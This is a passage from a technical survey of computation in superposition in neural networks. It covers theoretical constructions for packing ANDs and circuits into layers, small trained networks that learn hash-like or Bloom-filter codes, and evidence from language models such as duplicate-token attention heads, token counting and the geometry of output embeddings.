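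The construction scales poorly with the number of active features. With k active features, the width grows by a further factor of k2^k log m, and k2^k alone is more than a million at k = 16. The width is close to the best possible for two active features, but we can learn almost nothing from the construction about layers with dozens.

### Keeping errors from growing

Routing layers can be stacked to any depth because each one produces exact zeros and ones. Values read from the all-pairs layer are only accurate to within ε, and each neuron in the next layer adds up many of them, so the errors can grow with every layer.

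The gap between the readings for "present" and "absent" therefore matters. If the two can come arbitrarily close, a further layer with weights of bounded size can't create a clear gap in its output, so even slight noise would cause mistakes. Hänni and colleagues argue that the layer may be unable to separate the AND of two features at all, but their example doesn't quite show this. In it, each feature is present when its reading is above zero, and the smaller of two readings x and y, which is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y), is above zero exactly when both features are present.

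Hänni and colleagues propose a correction layer that rounds, whereas vector symbolic architectures look up the closest known symbol. The layer assigns each feature to about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign for each. It estimates the features from the old, noisy vector and adds the signed estimates to the assigned neurons. If all estimates were perfect, every neuron would hold a whole number. A staircase function made of several ReLUs therefore rounds each total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, which removes all interference smaller than 1/3.

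Some error remains because two active features may share a neuron. With d = 10,000 neurons and k = 4 active features, each feature has 50 neurons, so a collision in one of them changes the reading by 1/50. The error is generally about √(k/d), up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't depend on how noisy the input was, as long as the rounding worked.

A network can imitate a deep circuit of AND gates and similar logical operations by alternating AND layers with correction layers. If the circuit has m gates per layer and at most k of them are active at any stage, the network needs a width of about m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, and twice the circuit's depth. The network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

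For a fixed k, the theorem lets m grow almost as fast as d^1.5, which is a million for 10,000 neurons. But at that width, the correction layer can't handle even 100,000 features. With four features active, each neuron would receive estimates of 500 features. If each estimate is off by about 0.02, which is the error the correction layer itself leaves, the total error has a standard deviation of √500 × 0.02 ≈ 0.45, and rounding can correct errors only up to 1/3. So the advantage over one neuron per feature appears only in much wider layers, at least for this version of the design.

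### Packing whole networks into one

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from AND gates to arbitrary small networks. It argues that if there are T small networks with n parameters each, and only k are active on any given input, one large network with about kTn parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can compute all of them. The number of small networks that fit therefore depends on how many weights the large network has rather than how many neurons, in line with the counting argument of Adler and Shavit. Each neuron of a small network is copied onto several neurons of the large one, which other small networks also use, and averaging the copies recovers its value.

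The original calculation turned out to be wrong for networks with several layers, because the noise grows too much from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrects it with a new assignment of neurons, in which any two neurons from different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network. If each circuit has c neurons per layer, the number of circuits that fit is at most about

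T ≈ d²/(k²c²)

up to logarithms. With d = 4,096, c = 8 and k = 4, the formula gives about 16,000 circuits, whose layers would need 131,000 neurons if each circuit had its own. The true number would be lower because of the logarithms, and the post doesn't work out the constant.

In this analysis, the largest error in the network is noise that passes through the weights of inactive circuits. In the first layer, the designer can place the inputs so that each circuit starts without error. The active circuits then leak small signals into the neurons of inactive ones. In the second layer, the weights of the inactive circuits pass these signals on, partly into neurons that active circuits are using. Because these weights are present even when their circuits are inactive, the noise depends on all T circuits, not just the k active ones.

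If every neuron passed on such signals, the noise would be multiplied by about √(Tc/d) at each layer. This factor is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network, so the noise would soon overwhelm the signal. The new construction requires that small disturbances have no effect on inactive circuits. Neurons used only by inactive circuits then stay at zero, and noise can spread only through neurons that an active circuit also uses. This works if each circuit occupies a small fraction of the layer. The post suggests that any method of computing in superposition over several layers will need something similar.

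Linsefors built a small example by hand and found that details the mathematical analysis had left vague, such as how an inactive circuit ignores noise, mattered in practice. In *Rotations in Superposition*, a later hand-coded example, the signal that marks a circuit as active has copies in six pairs of neurons. More copies would have made the signal more robust, but in a network of that size they would have broken the rule that circuits share at most one neuron.

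### From existence to training

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. The usual training objective may even make them harder to find. With 1,000 features and four of them active, only six of the 499,500 possible pairwise ANDs are true, so a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.000012. The theorems require small errors on every output, but meeting that requirement barely lowers the average loss.

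Training may also produce weights quite different from those in the theoretical constructions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the constructions generally rely on sparse weights, which keep irrelevant inputs away from each neuron. The network trained on the all-pairs task in that paper learned dense circuits instead, though other small trained networks have learned codes that resemble the constructions. Hänni and colleagues show that wide layers with random, untrained weights already make ANDs readable, so a readable AND doesn't prove that a network learned to compute it.

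The assumptions about the data are just as uncertain. The proofs about ANDs require features that are either present or absent, while many features in real networks may vary continuously. Bushnaq and Mendel add that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the way that would make circuits worth packing together. Experiments on small networks can address some of these questions, but inactive circuits pass on noise only from the second layer onward, so training a network with one computing layer can't show whether gradient descent learns to control that noise.

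## What small trained networks learn to do

Researchers have trained small networks on tasks with known features and examined the weights to see whether gradient descent finds codes like the hand-built ones. All the networks described here have a single hidden layer. Some learned codes that look like hash functions, while others gave half the features a neuron each and dropped the rest. The result depended on the task, the loss function and the nonlinear steps the network could use.

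### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues trained the first such network in 2022. Its task was to output the absolute value of each input feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two neurons per feature. Their network had 40 hidden neurons for 100 features, enough to compute 20 of the absolute values exactly. When most features were usually present, neurons specialized in single features. As the features became rarer, more neurons responded to several features.

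The training loss was a squared error that gave each successive feature less weight. The outputs also passed through a second ReLU with a bias, which can remove small amounts of interference. Later experiments without it had very different results.

### A network that learned a Bloom filter

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the closest match to a textbook sketch. The network receives a weighted sum of the vectors of k tokens, with the tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary and the weights random and positive. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the token vectors have to overlap. The network is trained to give each of the k tokens a probability of 1/k, whatever its weight, and every other token a probability of zero. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability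 distribution is from another.

After training, the weights from tokens to hidden neurons fell into two separate groups, high and low, with no visible pattern to which weights were high. Each token therefore had a binary code, given by the neurons for which its weight was high. The weights from neurons to output tokens were negative exactly where the corresponding input weights were high.

Gibson wrote down an exact construction that the network seems to approximate. Each token gets a random set of h cells in the residual stream, and the computation has three steps:

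1. The input adds up the codes of the k tokens. A cell's value depends on how many of the codes include it and on the weights of those tokens.
2. One neuron per cell subtracts whatever exceeds a fixed level b. The cell then contains x − ReLU(x − b) = min(x, b). If every token's weight is at least b, each cell in the union of the codes now holds exactly b, and all other cells hold zero.
3. Each output token's score is the sum of its own cells. A token whose cells all lie in the union scores hb, and a token that misses one cell scores (h − 1)b.

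The second step caps the sum at b, just as min(1, Ax) caps a linear sketch at 1 to turn it into a Bloom filter. The neurons only subtract in this step, which is why their output weights are negative. The AND across cells comes from the softmax, which converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If each cell adds 5 to a token's score, a token that misses one cell gets e^(−5), or about 0.7%, of the probability of a token that matches every cell.

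The trained network behaved in much the same way. The values of the cells in the union of the codes varied widely before the hidden layer but lay in a narrow range after it.

The network's errors also looked like those of a Bloom filter. On most inputs, it gave nearly all the probability to the k tokens in the input. In rare cases, it spread the probability about evenly over k + 1 tokens, including one that was not in the input but whose code lay entirely inside the union of the other tokens' codes. Tokens whose codes had a single cell outside the union received a small share.

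These errors are more likely when the codes of the input tokens overlap little, because together they cover more cells. Overlap among the features active on one input therefore helps here, although it is harmful when a network reads features by inner products.

The width this method needs follows from the false-positive formula. With the best number of hash functions, h = (d/k) ln 2, half of the cells are in the union, and a given absent token matches with probability 2^(−h). The expected number of false matches among m tokens is then at most m · 2^(−h). Setting this equal to δ gives h = log₂(m/δ), and therefore

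d = hk/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 k log₂(m/δ)

For k = 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and δ = 1%, this is 14.4 × 22.3 ≈ 321 cells, with each token assigned to about 22 of them. Reducing δ to 0.01% adds only 96 cells. With 321 cells, an input of 12 tokens would produce 0.15 false matches on average, and an input of 20 would produce about 80. Gibson likewise found that the trained network still worked on inputs with somewhat more tokens than it was trained on.

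Random directions read by inner products would work poorly for this task, because every reading contains some interference and the right tokens would get unequal scores. By the formula from Vompa, keeping all readings within 0.5 of their true values takes about 1,300 dimensions, and keeping them within 0.05 takes 100 times as many. A Bloom filter gives all the right tokens the same score and makes all its errors on rare inputs.

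Gibson's explanation is incomplete. The high weights vary in size, which the construction doesn't require. The network gives the right tokens almost equal probabilities, but adding up the weights in each token's code predicts larger differences, so some other part of the weights must even them out. Gibson also leaves open whether the codes have the best density for a Bloom filter, and says there is no evidence that language models use this method.

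### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

In Gibson's task, the network only has to identify which tokens are present. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* on a task that also requires a nonlinear function of each feature. The network receives 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero at any one time, and the correct output for each is x_i + ReLU(x_i). A residual connection carries the x_i part, so the network's 50 neurons have to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

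The obvious solution gives 50 features one neuron each and ignores the other 50. When a feature is active, its ReLU is zero half the time, and the ReLU's square averages 1/3 the rest of the time. Ignoring an active feature therefore gives an average squared error of 1/6. Since the solution ignores only half of the features, its average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.0833, per active feature.

The trained network did better than this and responded to all 100 features. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

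Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the advantage had another source. The network's inputs do not enter the residual stream separately. A fixed random matrix first turns them into 100 almost perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose reads them back at the end. Because the directions overlap slightly, the residual connection returns each x_i plus small amounts of the other inputs. The neurons can reduce the loss by correcting this. Their task is therefore equivalent to learning

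y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the inputs.

With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When M was a random matrix, the loss fell as the typical size of its entries grew to about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. Bhagat and colleagues also tested whether mixing only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, and the loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution.

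A calculation with one active input suggests how extra terms in the target can make the task easier. If input j is 1 and the rest are zero, the correct output is column j of I + M, where I is the identity matrix and M contains the extra terms. Fifty neurons can reproduce at most 50 independent directions of this matrix. Without M, all 100 directions are equally large, so dropping any 50 causes the same error. Adding M makes some directions larger and others smaller, so a network can keep the large ones. The trained neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 largest directions of I + M.

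Bhagat and colleagues derived a set of weights from M alone. These weights also beat the obvious solution and reproduced the general shape of the loss curve, but their loss was higher than the trained network's, so Bhagat and colleagues have not fully explained the network. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

### The same task with a different loss

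Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing. Their network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and 100 outputs, where output i should equal ReLU(x_i). Each input is nonzero 2% of the time, so two are active on average. Trained on squared error, the network again learned half of the features and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well.

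The two solutions differ greatly in how evenly they spread the error. With squared error, the standard deviation of the error across features was about as large as its mean. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the standard deviation was between 3% and 5% of the mean. Ten training runs at each setting gave nearly the same result. On the fourth-power loss, the obvious solution was about 28 times worse than the trained network.

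As in Gibson's network, the input weights fell into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. The large weights gave every feature a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. When a feature was positive, the neurons in its code became active, and the small negative weights kept the others at zero. When the feature was negative, the neurons in its code stayed inactive.

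To test whether these codes identify features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that feature i produced on its own code and placed them on the neurons of feature j's code. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, feature j then had the largest output. A feature's identity therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on their exact values.

The output layer is almost the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard best approximation to an inverse of a linear map. Given the codes, three numbers are enough to reproduce most of the network: the weight inside a code, the weight outside it, and a scale factor for the pseudoinverse. With the best values, this simplified network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network.

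The same three-number description also works with codes that the researchers made up. Random codes of five neurons gave 1.90 times the loss of the trained codes. Swapping neurons between the random codes to reduce their overlaps lowered this to 1.36 times, and also making every neuron belong to the same number of codes lowered it to 1.12 times. The network therefore doesn't need the particular codes that training found, as long as its codes overlap little and share the neurons evenly.

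Some of the difference from the trained network remains unexplained. Neurons that belong to more codes have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation among the large weights, but the weights still vary when the codes are designed so that every neuron belongs to the same number of them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see the network as an example of the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed. The match is partial because the theory concerns ANDs of binary features, while each of the network's outputs depends on a single continuous input.

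### Why the exponent matters

The effect of the loss can be worked out for inputs with one active feature. Suppose the feature has strength 1 and the network outputs g for it instead of 1. The output layer is linear, so the rank argument that limits linear readouts applies. For 100 features and 50 neurons, if all features share the neurons evenly, the squares of the 99 other outputs add up to at least g². The total squared error is then at least

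(1 − g)² + g²

which is smallest at g = 1/2, where it equals 0.5. The obvious solution has an error of 0 for half of the features and 1 for the other half, which also averages 0.5. Squared error therefore gives sharing no advantage when features are active one at a time. With several active at once, sharing is probably worse, since a positive and a negative input can partly cancel in a neuron that reads both.

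For the fourth power, the obvious solution still averages 0.5. But if the interference in a shared code is spread evenly, each of the 99 other outputs is off by g/√99, and the total is

(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99

The minimum is 0.0056, at g = 0.82. Because errors are raised to the fourth power, many small ones add little to the loss, while an omitted feature still adds a lot. In the trained network, outputs for active features averaged 0.81 times the correct value. The obvious solution was 28 times worse in the experiment and is 89 times worse in this calculation, which assumes perfectly even interference and only one active feature.

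The choice of exponent would matter less if the output had its own nonlinear step. The absolute-value network and the pentagon network, which only stores features, both applied a ReLU to their outputs. This ReLU can remove small interference before the loss is computed. Trained with squared error, the first network learned to share neurons between features, and the second learned to share dimensions. The softmax in Gibson's network has a similar effect because it turns small gaps in score into large differences in probability. A language model's training loss is also computed from softmax probabilities, so it may not push hidden layers toward the same solution as squared error on each feature would.

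### Networks trained on logical formulas

Unlike the last two tasks, computing logical formulas made of ANDs requires combining features. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks on such formulas to see whether gradient descent finds codes like the output channels of Adler and Shavit's construction. In one example, a network with 16 hidden neurons receives 16 true-or-false inputs, grouped into eight pairs. Its single output should be true if both inputs in at least one pair are true.

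They looked mainly at the signs of the weights. Among neurons with a positive weight to the output, the two inputs of a pair had nearly identical columns of weights. For example, the paired inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights to the same six neurons. These neurons also had negative biases, so one active input had little effect on them, but two together activated them. This is the AND from the hand-built networks, ReLU(x + y − 1), with learned numbers in place of the 1s.

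The codes overlap, so two inputs from different pairs can also push the output partway toward "true". Inputs 3 and 4 do this because they share two of these neurons. Neurons with a negative weight to the output counteract this effect. Inputs 3 and 4 both have positive weights to one such neuron, which pushes the output back toward "false". Inputs 3 and 11 have weights of opposite sign to that neuron, so they largely cancel. The hand-built channels for ANDs contain no such opposing neurons.

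Adler and colleagues recovered the formula from the weights alone. They took the absolute values of the first layer's weights and matched each input with the one whose column was most strongly correlated with its own. They tested this on ten random formulas for each of several network sizes. When a network had enough training data to learn its formula well, the matching was almost always completely correct. The method exploits a very simple structure, in which every input belongs to exactly one pair.

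This example doesn't require computation in superposition, since 16 neurons are more than enough for eight ANDs. The neurons responded to several pairs anyway. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to reach a solution with overlapping codes because there are many more of these than solutions with separate codes.

They also tested formulas with up to 64 ANDs of four inputs each, chosen from 32 inputs, on networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons. Training errors began to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. About half of the neurons had positive weights to the output, so at that point there were about two ANDs per positively weighted neuron. This is some evidence that ANDs share neurons, though much less than in the hand-built layers, which compute many more ANDs than they have neurons. The single output also makes the task easier, because the network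 never has to identify which AND was true.

### Learned codes and random codes

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested the common view that codes with small overlaps are a sign that training has found an efficient arrangement. They trained 400 small networks on the compressed-computation task without mixing and compared their codes with untrained random ones. The networks had 50 to 400 neurons and two or four times as many features.

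For a given code, they calculated the smallest average squared interference that any linear readout can achieve and divided it by the theoretical minimum for a code of that size, so the best possible ratio is 1. With 50 neurons and 100 features, networks trained on the fourth power of the error had a ratio of 1.0006. But random codes had a ratio of 1.02, so being close to the minimum shows almost nothing about what a network has learned. Networks trained on squared error had a ratio of 18.6. A ratio this high would result if the hidden layer barely represented half of the features, which fits the solution that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found.

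Even a useless code can reach the minimum ratio. If 100 features are assigned to 50 neurons, two per neuron, the ratio is exactly 1, although no readout can tell apart the two features that share a neuron. The ratio measures how evenly interference is spread, and this assignment spreads it perfectly evenly.

Borobia and colleagues therefore also measured a worst case. For every feature, they calculated how many features can be active before some combination defeats every possible linear readout with a threshold. A value of 4.5, for example, means that detection is always possible with four active features but not with five. These are the values for the worst feature in each type of code, with twice as many features as neurons:

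| Neurons | Trained on fourth power | Untrained random code | Trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 1.1 |

Training on the fourth power raises the limit by one to two features. The limit for random codes grows about as fast as the square root of the width, as the worst-case theorem of Garg and colleagues would suggest, since it requires a width of roughly k² for k active features. The limit for trained codes grows more slowly, and their advantage over random codes shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Borobia and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects a real ceiling or too little training, because they trained networks of all sizes for the same number of steps.

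The networks were trained on continuous inputs, but these tests use features that are either present or absent. The limits are also set by the worst combinations of features, which a network may rarely encounter.

### Hashing or almost perpendicular directions

A sparse binary code can be both a hash and a set of almost perpendicular directions. These descriptions differ in how the network decodes the code. In the network trained on the fourth power, each code uses five or six neurons, and two codes share about half a neuron on average, so the inner product of their unit vectors is around 0.1.

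| Network | Code | Readout | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson, token sets | Random binary code for each token | Cap on each cell, then a sum and a softmax | An extra token, on rare inputs |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, fourth power | Binary code of five to seven neurons | Linear | Small errors in many outputs |
| Same task, squared error | One neuron for each of half the features | Linear | Half of the features missing |
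| Adler and colleagues, formulas | Overlapping sets of neurons, one for each AND | Weighted sum and a threshold, with opposing neurons | Errors once there are as many ANDs as neurons |

Only Gibson's network reads its code the way a Bloom filter does. The fourth-power network stores features in hashed cells but reads them linearly, like a random projection, so its errors are small and frequent.

A new linear readout fitted to a trained network may also miss information that the network uses. Borobia and colleagues compared each network's own output layer with linear probes, which are readouts fitted to examples of the hidden activations. In every 400-neuron network trained on the fourth power, the output layer could identify the full set of active features at higher loads than the probes could, by an average of two more active features. The probes could have represented the same output layer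 exactly, but the fitting procedure didn't find it. The procedure was not generally weak, because the probes did better than the standard pseudoinverse readout on untrained codes. A fitted probe's poor result therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing, even in a network with only one hidden layer.

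## Evidence inside language models

The evidence from language models is less direct than the evidence from small networks, because researchers knew which features to look for in the small networks and have no such list for a language model. Some studies record how one part of a model behaves on chosen inputs. Others measure the geometry of its weights, such as how much the directions in a matrix overlap. To show that a model uses a proposed algorithm, researchers must also change something inside it and find that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

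### Attention heads that detect repeated tokens

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Balogh searched three sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M for heads that concentrate this weight on earlier copies of the current token. The test sentences came in groups of three. The first repeats a word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". The second has no repeated word, and the third replaces the repeat with a synonym, such as "physician".

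Four of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 attended strongly from a repeated word to its first occurrence. They put 51 to 146 times as much weight there as they put on a random earlier position when the word was not a repeat. The highest ratio among the other heads was 2.7. The four heads almost never missed a repeat, and their ratios were still between 15 and 54 on 761 passages from Wikipedia. A randomly initialized copy of the model had no such heads, so training produced them.

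Balogh compares these heads to Bloom filters. A head that stored the set of earlier tokens in a fixed number of bits should produce more false positives as the number of distinct tokens increases. Balogh tested this with 200-token prompts, varying the number of distinct tokens and filling the remaining places with padding. A new token counted as a false positive if it put more than 10% of its attention weight on the earlier text. In the columns below, L0H5 means head 5 in layer 0.

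| Distinct tokens | L0H5 | L0H1 | L1H11 | L3H0 | Ordinary heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 0.7% | 4.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

L3H0 had looked like the best example in an earlier version of the experiment, where prompts with more distinct tokens were also longer. Its false positives fitted the Bloom filter formula with an R² of 0.99 and a capacity of 59 bits. When prompt length was held constant, it had a false positive on every new token, like ordinary heads. Balogh concluded that L3H0 puts weight on all earlier text and that its curve had come from prompt length.

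L1H11 passed this control. The formula fits its five points almost perfectly, with about 5 bits and 0.86 hash functions. But three of the points are at 100%, and a formula with two adjustable numbers can easily match the other two. A different mechanism also predicts nearly the same curve. If the head compared the new token with each earlier token separately, and each comparison had an 18% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match among k tokens would be 1 − 0.82^k, which is 63% for five tokens and 98% for 20. This is also the false-positive formula for a 5-bit filter with one hash function, so the curve isn't evidence for one mechanism over the other.

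L0H5 and L0H1 fit the Bloom filter description even less well. Each head uses keys of 64 numbers, and Balogh calculates that a 64-bit filter holding 180 tokens would have a false-positive rate of about 94%, while these heads stay at or below 4%. Attention keeps a key for every earlier token, so at 180 tokens each head has 11,520 numbers to compare against and doesn't need to compress the set.

Each key still involves some compression, since its 64 numbers have to distinguish about 50,000 possible tokens. Errors should therefore depend on how similar the tokens are, and a further experiment found that they do. Balogh replaced the second occurrence of a word with other words at various distances from it in GPT-2's embedding space. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, the false-positive rates were 37% for L0H5, 58% for L0H1 and 85% for L1H11. At 0.4, they were 0%, 0% and 1%. The hash functions of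 an ordinary Bloom filter ignore similarity, so Balogh suggests a distance-sensitive variant in which similar items tend to share cells. But comparing keys one at a time would have the same effect without any shared cells.

To test whether the heads matter for prediction, Balogh replaced the outputs of all four with their average values. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose by 9.3% on sentences with repeats and by 13.0% on sentences without them. If the heads only signaled repeats, perplexity should have risen more on the sentences with repeats. Setting the heads' outputs to zero worsened predictions only on sentences with repeats, but zeroing other heads gave wildly varying results, so Balogh trusts the averaging results more.

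Three of the heads were already known as "duplicate-token heads", a type that Wang and colleagues identified in 2022, and they rank first, second and fourth among those in GPT-2 small. Balogh shows that they respond to repeated words in general, not only to repeated names, and describes the evidence as behavioral. This evidence supports the claim that the heads test for membership, but it doesn't show that they use a Bloom filter to do so. The simpler explanation is that they look up each token in an uncompressed list.

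### Counting tokens

A transformer that must count tokens from a large vocabulary might store the counts in something like a count-min sketch. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two methods for counting how often the last token of a text has occurred.

In the histogram method, each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and an attention head averages the n tokens of the text with equal weights. Multiplying the average by n gives all the counts at once. This is a linear sketch in which A is the identity matrix, so the number of dimensions d must be at least the vocabulary size m. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if m is at least 2d, some texts cause an error of at least order √n. For example, with random directions in 1,024 dimensions, 100 copies of one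 token would typically shift the count of any other token by about 3.

The second method, CountAttend, computes the count from attention weights instead of keeping a table of counts. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so each of c copies gets a weight of 1/c, and the neurons that follow convert 1/c into c. This takes only about log m dimensions, but the number of neurons has to grow in proportion to the length of the text, because converting 1/c accurately becomes harder as c grows. Like the duplicate-token heads, this method relies on stored keys and searches them for something specified before the search begins.

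Counting how often the most frequent token occurs is harder because it involves every token's count. Yehudai and colleagues again use set disjointness. If the first half of a text lists one set and the second half another, some token occurs twice exactly when the sets share an element. In a one-layer transformer, only attention can carry this information between the halves, so the product of dimensions, heads and bits per number must be at least on the order of the smaller of m and n. For 2,048 dimensions, eight heads and 16 bits, this product is about 262,000, so the bound does not rule out finding the highest count in a list of a few hundred tokens.

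For deeper transformers, there is a bound on how strongly the output must react to small changes in the input. The bound depends on the vocabulary size m through the factor m^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, this factor is only 1.006, so a large vocabulary has almost no effect on the bound at the width of a real language model.

The effect of width was clearer in small transformers. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions to count every token in random sequences, using vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Errors grew with vocabulary size, and wider networks could handle larger vocabularies before doing no better than guessing. The paper calls this a sharp transition at d = m, where the width equals the vocabulary size, but it also describes the decline as steady. Extra layers and heads delayed the decline. A larger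 vocabulary also gave the networks more counts to output and made each token rarer, so the experiment doesn't show that overlapping directions alone caused the errors.

Yehudai and colleagues also asked four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters for an immediate count. As the lists became longer, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 failed badly, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did much better. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger share of code, mathematics and logic in the training data of the two better models. Width doesn't explain it, since Qwen did better than Llama with a narrower residual stream (2,048 dimensions against 3,072).

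Later studies looked inside models that miscount. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) compares prompts where five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters fail with prompts where they succeed. The models spread their attention almost equally widely over the list in both cases, so the failures weren't caused by attention settling on a few copies of the repeated token. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes a study of letter counting that found the correct count in the early and middle layers and traced the error to later layers that suppressed it. A wrong answer therefore isn't evidence that the internal count is wrong, let alone that a sketch has overflowed.

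The best evidence of a mechanism comes from *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which covers six open-weight models, including the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b. The researchers replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items in one list with the corresponding states from another list, without changing the text, and checked whether the model continued from the transplanted count. It did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Transplants from lists with the same count had no effect.

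The transplant would not have changed these models' answers if they had counted from the text again at the end, so some models seem to keep a running count as they process the text, as a streaming algorithm does. But a running count is a single number. To show that a model uses something like a count-min sketch, researchers would need to find many counts that share the same dimensions and show that the model's errors result from their overlaps.

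### Token directions in the output layer

The output layer of a language model has one direction for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its direction with the final activation vector. Vocabularies are much larger than the number of dimensions, d, so these directions have to overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the overlaps in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with up to 72 billion parameters. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/d, though the data were too noisy to fit a line.

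Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. No arrangement of m directions can have an average below (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), which is 98% of 1/d for 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions. An average this close to the minimum is therefore not evidence that training has found a special arrangement, as was also the case in the small trained networks.

Trained directions do differ from random ones on a more sensitive measure. Borobia and colleagues calculated the smallest average interference that a linear readout could achieve with each of 40 matrices from released models and sparse autoencoders. This interference was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 0.05% for random codes of the same shapes. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized model came within 0.7% of the minimum, so most of the larger excesses must reflect what the models had learned.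 Training had made the directions less evenly spread than random ones, perhaps because related features, like related words, have similar directions.

Liu and colleagues also use the overlaps to explain why wider models predict text better. In their toy model, all features have directions of similar length, and the loss falls as 1/d because the squared interference does. They argue that the softmax loss of a language model should behave in the same way when overlaps are small. To test this, they fitted the losses of the four model families on four text collections with the formula

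loss = C/d^a + a constant

The fit allowed a different constant for each combination of model family and text collection, but used the same C and a for all of them. The best-fitting exponent was a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

This exponent could have other explanations. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know how the loss depends on depth. They have to assume that the contributions of width and depth to the loss fall at similar rates.

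Superposition alone doesn't guarantee a loss proportional to 1/d, even in the toy model. Liu and colleagues used a training rule that pushed every direction toward length one, which forced the network to represent all features. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained similar networks to minimize only the reconstruction error, with 10,000 equally common features and about 50 active at once. Narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions but omitted many, and extra width reduced their loss only slowly. The loss began to fall as 1/d once the network was wide enough to represent every feature.

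This critical width grows as k log(m/k), like the number of dimensions needed in compressed sensing. Nobody knows m or k for a language model's inner layers, so it is unclear whether those layers are wider than the critical width. The output layer is easier to assess because its features are tokens, and the model needs a direction for every token it can produce. The overlaps between these directions are evidence about the geometry of that layer, but they don't show that earlier layers store or compute other features in the same way.

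### Testing for error correction

A network that computes in superposition over several layers has to suppress interference without suppressing features. According to the theory of Hänni and colleagues, it must therefore respond differently to feature directions than to other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this difference in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

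Small changes to an activation vector often have almost no effect on later layers. One experiment in Gemma-2-9B built on this observation by rotating the vector at an early layer toward a chosen direction and measuring how far it could rotate before the activations near the end of the model changed by a set amount. The experiment tested two directions separately, then mixtures of the two.

Let a_1 and a_2 be the distances needed along each direction alone. If a mixture has to include a distance of a along the first and b along the second, they describe the boundary by

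(a/a_1)^p + (b/a_2)^p = 1

At p = 2, the boundary is an ellipse, and the model responds to a mixture the same way as to the pure directions once their sensitivities are on the same scale. With a larger p, mixtures have less effect. At infinite p, each direction has its own threshold, and the boundary is a rectangle.

A response with p = 2 cannot single out more than d directions in a layer with d dimensions, because it depends on a d × d matrix, which has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. Error correction in superposition therefore requires p > 2.

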